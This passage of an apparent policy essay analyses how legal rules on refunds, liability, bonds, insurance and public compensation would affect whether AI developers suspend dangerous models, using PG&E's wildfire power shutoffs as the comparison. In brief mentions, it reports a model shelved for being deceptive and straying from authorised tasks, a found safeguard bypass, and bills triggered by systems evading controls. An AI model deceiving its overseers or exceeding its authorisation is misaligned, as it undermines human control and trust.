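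The CPUC cannot award damages to customers, but it can penalise a utility. It penalised PG&E $106 million for the 2019 shutoffs, mostly for failing to warn people. PG&E's website had failed, its maps were inaccurate, and about 50,000 customers had received no advance notice, including about 1,100 registered as having medical needs. The company had already given customers $86 million in bill credits at the governor's request, and the CPUC counted these towards the penalty, so PG&E's shareholders had to pay another $20 million. The $106 million was only about 4% of what Gantner had claimed, although no court tested his figure.

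This penalty was for carrying out the shutoffs badly, so PG&E could have avoided it and still cut the power. The CPUC was more cautious about punishing the decision to cut the power. It found that PG&E had not properly weighed the risks to people without electricity, but said it was reluctant to impose a fine and instead adjusted what the company could charge. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported a proposal to temporarily stop utilities from collecting revenue for electricity they did not sell during shutoffs. Without such a rule, a utility might lose almost nothing by cutting the power.

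### Were there too many shutoffs?

A utility that pays for fires but not for shutoffs is in the same position as the developer with the 0.38% threshold, so it will probably cut the power too often. Horing and colleagues tested whether the 2019 shutoffs were worth their cost. They used simulations of fires that might have started from damaged lines if the power had been on, then estimated the effects of the fires and of the lost electricity on each county's economy.

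The shutoffs prevented a lot of damage, but on average they left the state slightly worse off, and some counties lost up to 1% of their economic welfare. Most shutoffs prevented no fire damage, but a few prevented a catastrophe. A cautious official might still have chosen the shutoffs, because in the worst 5% of simulated fire seasons, fires would have cost some counties 5% or more of their welfare.

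This result could be wrong in either direction. The study counted only damage to buildings and their contents, and adding deaths and smoke could turn the small net cost into a benefit. But the simulations relied on the utilities' own reports of damage to their lines, and the utilities had a reason to exaggerate the fires they had prevented. If all 35 simulated fires had happened, they would have destroyed about ten times as much as that year's real fires, so the researchers assumed an average of 4.5, the usual number of large fires that utilities started each year.

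Even if the shutoffs were too frequent, the liability rules may not have been the cause. Utilities were already liable for fires when San Diego Gas & Electric first asked for permission to shut off power in 2009, yet shutoffs became common only a decade later, after the CPUC had approved them and several disastrous fires had occurred. PG&E was also bankrupt and inexperienced at shutoffs in 2019. Brookings (2024) found that most American utilities had not visibly taken even basic precautions until they had caused a costly fire themselves, which suggests that companies may respond more to recent losses than to the risk of future ones.

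Shutoffs may also have created risks that a utility did not have to pay for. An article in *Resources* warned that people expecting more shutoffs might buy petrol generators, which can also start fires. Customers of a suspended AI model could likewise move to one with weaker safeguards. The losses may also have fallen unevenly. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) found that two of the three large utilities cut the power more often to lines serving poorer communities, though this alone does not prove that these utilities were less careful with poorer customers.

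### Cutting power more selectively

Courthouse News reports that the utilities shut off power 26 times in 2020, and that regulators again found they had given too little notice and had not explained how they decided. The CPUC proposed $22 million in new fines. Southern California Edison called its share "excessive and unnecessary" and said the regulator had ignored its progress since the shutoffs, according to Axios' *California regulator to fine utilities $22M over power shutoffs* (2022).

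In 2021 PG&E began using a narrower precaution. It adjusted the safety switches on its lines so that, in dangerous weather, they cut the power very quickly when something such as a branch touched a line. Customers keep their electricity unless there is a fault. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector*, compared similar high-risk days before and after the change. The new settings reduced a line's chance of starting a fire by 82%, with an uncertainty range of 67% to 90%.

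The settings were also much cheaper than burying lines or clearing more trees, even counting customers' losses from the extra power cuts. About 18% of the risk remained, so the utility might still need full shutoffs in the most dangerous weather. Warner and colleagues estimated that using both the settings and shutoffs could save around $30 billion compared with burying enough line to be equally safe.

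An AI developer can sometimes take a similar approach, as Anthropic did when it added a new filter to Fable 5. If such a filter had been ready on 12 June, a suspension would have caused the same losses but prevented much less harm.

It is hard to say whether the division of losses led PG&E to the new settings, because the company faced liability for fires, penalties for poorly run shutoffs and public anger at the same time. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on money they invest in equipment, which favoured a more expensive solution. PG&E still planned to bury 10,000 miles of line, which could cost its customers up to $60 billion.

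An AI developer would probably be less willing to suspend a model than PG&E was to shut off power in California. An AI developer's customers can often leave, while PG&E's customers could not easily get electricity over another company's lines. A utility can also recover some costs by raising its regulated prices. Finally, a fire that starts at a power line leaves physical evidence of who was responsible, and such evidence may be harder to find when a criminal has used an AI model.

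### A model shelved before release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, before any customer relied on the model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do.

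OpenAI lost the sales it would have made, and customers had to wait for a better model. But no deployer had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra, so none had to rebuild one in a hurry or pay refunds.

OpenAI's delay is consistent with the idea that companies act sooner when fewer people will lose money, but it is only weak evidence, because a deceptive model that strays from its tasks might have sold badly anyway. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by mid-November, which made the delay less costly. The nearest comparison is the withdrawal of Fable 5, but the government made that decision, so it does not show what Anthropic would have done on its own.

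A duty to compensate deployers would make flaws found before release much cheaper for the developer than those found later. In the 19-day example, suppose a delay before release costs the developer $38 million and a suspension afterwards costs it $285 million, including compensation. If a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a test would catch 80% of such flaws before release, the test saves the developer about $20 million on average. If the developer owed its customers nothing, a suspension would cost it the same $38 million as a delay, and the test would not reduce these costs.

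After release, the same duty could discourage the developer from testing, as in Shavell's example of the test well, unless it also expected to pay for the harm.

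## Which rules would make timely suspension affordable?

The easiest rule to justify would require developers to refund deployers for days without service, even if their contract says otherwise. This costs little and stops developers from keeping money for a model they have switched off, but it covers only a small part of what deployers lose. Larger payments are harder to arrange because a developer that must make them itself has a reason to leave a dangerous model running.

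Under a good rule, whoever decides should still suspend when it is worthwhile, deployers should still prepare fallbacks, and whoever owes money should be able to pay it. In the 19-day example, suspension is worthwhile if it has at least a 2.85% chance of preventing a $10 billion harm. A developer that bears only its own $38 million loss from the suspension, and could pay at most $1 billion for the harm, waits until that chance reaches 3.8%, which is slightly too late. The calculations below start from that developer.

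### What two shutdown bills say about costs

Neither the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, nor California's S.B. 1047 would compensate anyone for a shutdown. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

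When the Secretary writes rules under the bill about the controls developers must maintain, he or she must consider whether using those controls could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. But an emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident, and the text does not mention customers' losses. The developer must tell customers how the order may affect them, but only after receiving the order.

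Only the developer can appeal, and it has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, while the order stays in force. In the 19-day example, each day of suspension causes $15 million in losses across all parties, so they would lose up to $105 million during the appeal. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system back on. He would make emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials showed again that they were necessary.

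The bill doesn't protect developers from customers' contract claims or entitle customers to refunds. Good faith counts only when the Secretary sets a fine. These gaps matter more when developers choose to suspend a system than when they are ordered to, because providers' contracts usually excuse them from providing a service that the law forbids.

H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic. The bill requires an incident outside structured testing, such as a system evading its controls or unintentionally causing ten deaths, but Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing the model. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to allowing precautionary suspensions. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

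The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (S.B. 1047), which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, to describe in advance when they would do so, and to take account of any disruption a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure. Developers might therefore have had to consider a power company's losses before shutting a model down, but they would not have had to consider those of a legal research start-up.

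S.B. 1047 would also have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability for breaking the Act or shifted it to customers. This would not have helped a deployer recover income lost when a developer properly shut down a model, because the developer would not have broken the Act. The bill would have left other legal duties and remedies unchanged, so it would not have given developers immunity from contract claims.

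### Protection for developers that suspend in good faith

A legislature could stop customers from suing for breach of contract when a developer suspends a model that it reasonably believes is dangerous. Most developers barely need this protection, because their standard terms exclude lost profits. The protection would matter where large customers have negotiated better terms for themselves.

Suppose 50 of the 500 deployers in the example can each recover their $380,000. Suspending then costs the developer $57 million instead of $38 million, and its threshold for suspending rises to 5.7%. If the chance of preventing the harm is 5%, the developer leaves the model on. If the law protected it from the deployers' claims, it would suspend, which would benefit the people the model might have hurt. The 50 deployers would lose $19 million of compensation they had bargained for and probably paid for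 in higher prices.

A developer could abuse the protection by citing safety to escape an unprofitable contract. Defenders of the protection could answer that the developer should have to record its evidence before suspending and send it promptly to a regulator. Carelessness is harder to deal with. If a developer skips basic tests, discovers a flaw after release and suspends in good faith, its customers can fairly complain about the missing tests. But if they can sue over those tests for the income they lost in the suspension, the developer can still avoid paying by leaving the model on.

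Protection from claims over harm has the opposite effect on the developer's decision. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill and told Fortune (2026) that it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

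If the developer in the example expected to pay nothing for the harm, it would have no financial reason to suspend, however likely the harm was. It might lose the protection if it ignored a danger it knew about, since that could count as reckless, but that risk would also give it a reason not to look for dangers.

Stricter liability for harm would encourage suspension, but it could also give developers a new reason to hesitate. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. The bill's definition of catastrophe includes significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer might worry that switching off a model used by power companies would lead to a claim, although the bill covers harm that a model causes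 and has no provision on harm from its absence. A rule protecting suspensions made in good faith could remove that doubt.

### A refund that contracts cannot exclude

Under a fixed-price contract with no refund, a developer can profit from a suspension. If all 500 deployers pay $4,000 a day whether or not the model is available, the developer keeps its $2 million a day and saves the cost of running the model. It then has a reason to suspend at the slightest doubt, while its customers bear the losses.

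A compulsory refund for the missing days would cost the developer $38 million, the same amount it would lose if its customers paid by use, so its threshold would be 3.8%. Each deployer would get back $76,000 of its $456,000 loss. Deployers would receive the same refund with or without a fallback, so the rule gives them no reason to stop preparing one. The developer can probably afford the refund, since it amounts to about 5% of a year's revenue and the developer has already collected that money.

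Developers might raise their prices to cover the refunds. If such a suspension happened once in ten years, the refunds would average $3.8 million a year, or about 0.5% of the developer's revenue. Developers might also avoid the refund by offering a much weaker model and calling the service available. A law could prevent this by requiring the refund whenever the model named in the contract is unavailable, unless the customer accepts the substitute.

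S.B. 1047 and the Future of Life Institute's bill show how to stop a company from using a contract to avoid a duty, though they cover harm, not lost service. The institute argues that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the model. The same argument supports a refund for lost service.

### Reserves and bonds

A law could require each developer to set money aside in advance to compensate its customers for a suspension. To pay half of the deployers' losses, the developer in the example would need a reserve of $95 million. If its investors want a return of 8% and the reserve earns 4% in safe bonds, holding it costs $3.8 million a year. The reserve would help deployers most if the developer went bankrupt during the suspension, because the money would still be available to pay them.

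But a reserve makes the developer slower to suspend if it gets the unused money back. Suspending would then cost it $133 million, including its own loss, and its threshold would rise to 13.3%. If the developer instead had to pay the money permanently into a common compensation fund, the payment would no longer affect its decision and its threshold would return to 3.8%, unless a claim raised its later contributions.

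A developer might also try to meet the requirement with shares in its own subsidiaries, which could be worthless when customers needed the money. Having an outside trustee hold the reserve in government bonds would prevent this. A fixed requirement would hurt start-ups most, since few could find $95 million. The size of the reserve would therefore have to depend on a developer's sales.

A bond against harm works better than a reserve for customers. Suppose the developer's investors provide another $333 million, which they lose if the model causes the $10 billion harm. The developer now has $1.333 billion at stake, and its threshold falls to the correct 2.85%. The money has to be new, because setting aside part of the $1 billion the developer already has would give its owners no more to lose. Even with the bond, the victims would recover only about 13% of their losses.

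### Compulsory insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could make AI developers more careful, even though insurance normally weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer can charge risky companies more, inspect them and refuse to cover those that ignore its safety conditions. He thinks this works best where a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, though it did not fund the research.

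In the example, suppose the law requires the developer to buy $333 million of insurance against harm instead of posting a bond, and that suspension has a 3% chance of preventing the harm. Suspending would save the developer an expected $30 million and cost it $38 million, so without a contribution from anyone else it would keep the system running. Suspending would also save the insurer an expected $10 million, so the insurer could offer $9 million towards the cost, and both would be better off if the developer accepted. For this to work, the insurer would have to learn about the danger as soon as the developer did.

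Insurers may not supervise so well in practice. Trout cites critics who describe some insurers underpricing their policies to win customers and others encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. In response, he proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers and concerned only with catastrophes. He would not let developers meet the insurance requirement with their own captive insurers.

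Trout expects insurance to improve safety much less when the victims are a company's own customers, because they can already punish it by leaving. Deployers are the developer's customers, so this is a reason to insure harm rather than deployers' lost income. A legislature might still require insurers to cover income lost in deliberate suspensions, just to spread the losses, but if all 500 deployers used the same model, they would all file claims at once.

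### Public compensation for unfounded orders

A government could automatically pay part of the losses when a suspension order turns out to be unfounded, as British councils must for some safety notices. This would shift that share of the losses from businesses to taxpayers. The cost would depend heavily on how the law defines "unfounded".

If "unfounded" means that the suspension prevented no harm, the government will pay often, even when officials decide well. Suppose officials order 20 suspensions, each with a 5% chance of preventing a $10 billion harm. On average, 19 of them will prevent nothing, and paying half of the deployers' losses in those 19 cases would cost about $1.8 billion. If "unfounded" instead means that officials had no reasonable evidence at the time, the government would pay much less often, but deployers would need to see that evidence to make a claim.

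A safety agency that had to pay the $95 million itself would hesitate to act, but if the national treasury paid, officials would have less reason to check their evidence. As a compromise, the agency could pay a small share, perhaps 5%. It would then owe $4.75 million after an unfounded order, enough to notice but not enough to stop it from acting.

Officials could avoid paying by asking developers to suspend "voluntarily", so the scheme would need to cover documented requests. Developers could abuse the scheme by withholding evidence that would have reassured officials, or by welcoming an order against a model they already wanted to retire. Defenders of the scheme could answer that a developer that withheld evidence should receive nothing and should repay what its customers received. Fixed payments would still leave deployers a reason to prepare fallbacks, as with a compensation fund.

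### Payment for early reporting

Governments pay farmers who report sick animals promptly, and a similar condition could apply to AI developers. Suppose a public fund pays the deployers $95 million after any suspension, but reclaims it from the developer if the developer knew about the danger and reported it late. The deployers receive the money either way, because they could not have reported a danger they did not know about.

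This calculation assumes that reporting leads to a suspension. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else exposes the danger, too late to prevent the harm but soon enough to force a suspension. At a 3% chance of harm, silence costs the developer an expected $33.8 million without the repayment rule, less than the $38 million it loses by reporting. With the rule, silence costs an expected $43.3 million, so the developer reports. The chance of harm above which it reports falls from 3.4% to 2.5%, slightly below the correct threshold.

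The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to avoid learning about dangers. H.R. 9917 would give a developer 15 days to report an incident after it "becomes aware" of one. S.B. 1047 was stricter, allowing 72 hours, starting no later than when the developer learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Even that rule would not catch a developer that ran no tests, so the fund would also have to require testing.

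Developers might also protect themselves by reporting every odd result, and regulators could then miss the serious ones. The fund could reduce this risk by accepting only reports with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

### A minimum service without AI

All these rules move losses from one party to another or change who has a reason to act. Perez instead proposes reducing the losses. The law would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of essential services during an AI interruption, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Each industry would have its own rules.

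American rules already require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies, but according to Perez, none of these rules requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI. A second AI model would often be a cheaper fallback than trained staff and older software, but it would be useless if a government suspended all similar models at once.

Perez does not estimate the cost or say who should pay it. Suppose 50 of the 500 deployers are hospitals, and a 19-day suspension would cause $200 million of harm to their patients on top of the $285 million of other losses. Suspension would then be worthwhile only if it had more than a 4.85% chance of preventing the $10 billion harm. If a minimum service prevented $150 million of the harm to patients, the threshold would fall to 3.35%. At a 4% chance, suspension would therefore be worthwhile with the duty but not without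 it.

If preparing costs each hospital $200,000 a year for drills, extra staff and older software, the total is $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years. That is less than the $150 million saved by one suspension in ten years. If suspensions came only every 20 years, the preparation would cost $200 million per suspension and would not be worthwhile for this purpose alone. However, the same staff and software would help during ordinary outages and cyberattacks.

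Hospitals would pay first and would probably pass the cost on to patients, health insurers or taxpayers. Utilities could ask regulators to let them raise prices. A levy of about 1.4% of the developer's revenue could cover the hospitals' cost of $10 million a year, though hospitals might then spend more than they needed to. Without help, a small rural hospital might give up AI altogether, and its patients would lose the benefits.

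Hospitals could also satisfy the duty on paper with a plan that nobody had practised. Staff who have always relied on AI may be unable to do the work without it. A regulator could test these plans by making each hospital run for a day with its AI systems switched off.

### The rules compared

Unless the table says otherwise, each percentage is a threshold: the developer would suspend the system if doing so had at least that chance of preventing the $10 billion harm. The correct threshold is 2.85%, except in the last row, where harm to patients raises it.

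| Rule | Does the decider suspend when it should? | Do deployers still prepare fallbacks? | Can the payer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith protection | Nearly: 3.8%, instead of 5.7% with 50 strong contracts | Yes, because they bear their own losses | Nobody has to pay |
| Minimum refund | Nearly: 3.8%, instead of almost any probability under fixed prices | Yes | Probably: $38 million, already collected |
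| Returnable reserve for half of deployers' losses | No: 13.3% | Yes, if payments are fixed | Yes: $95 million, set aside in advance |
| $333 million bond against harm | Yes: 2.85% | Yes | Only about 13% of the harm, with the developer's own $1 billion |
| $333 million of compulsory insurance against harm | Yes, if the insurer learns of the danger and acts | Yes | Only about 13% of the harm, with the developer's own $1 billion |
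| Public compensation for unfounded orders | Officials may hesitate if their agency pays, or take less care if the treasury does | Yes, if payments are fixed | Yes, if the treasury pays the $95 million |
| Repayment after late reporting | Nearly: 2.5%, instead of 3.4% | Yes, if payments are fixed | Probably: $95 million is 13% of the developer's yearly revenue |
| Minimum service at 50 hospitals | Suspension becomes worthwhile at 3.35%, instead of 4.85% | Yes, because the law requires it | Large hospitals probably; small ones may need help with $200,000 a year |
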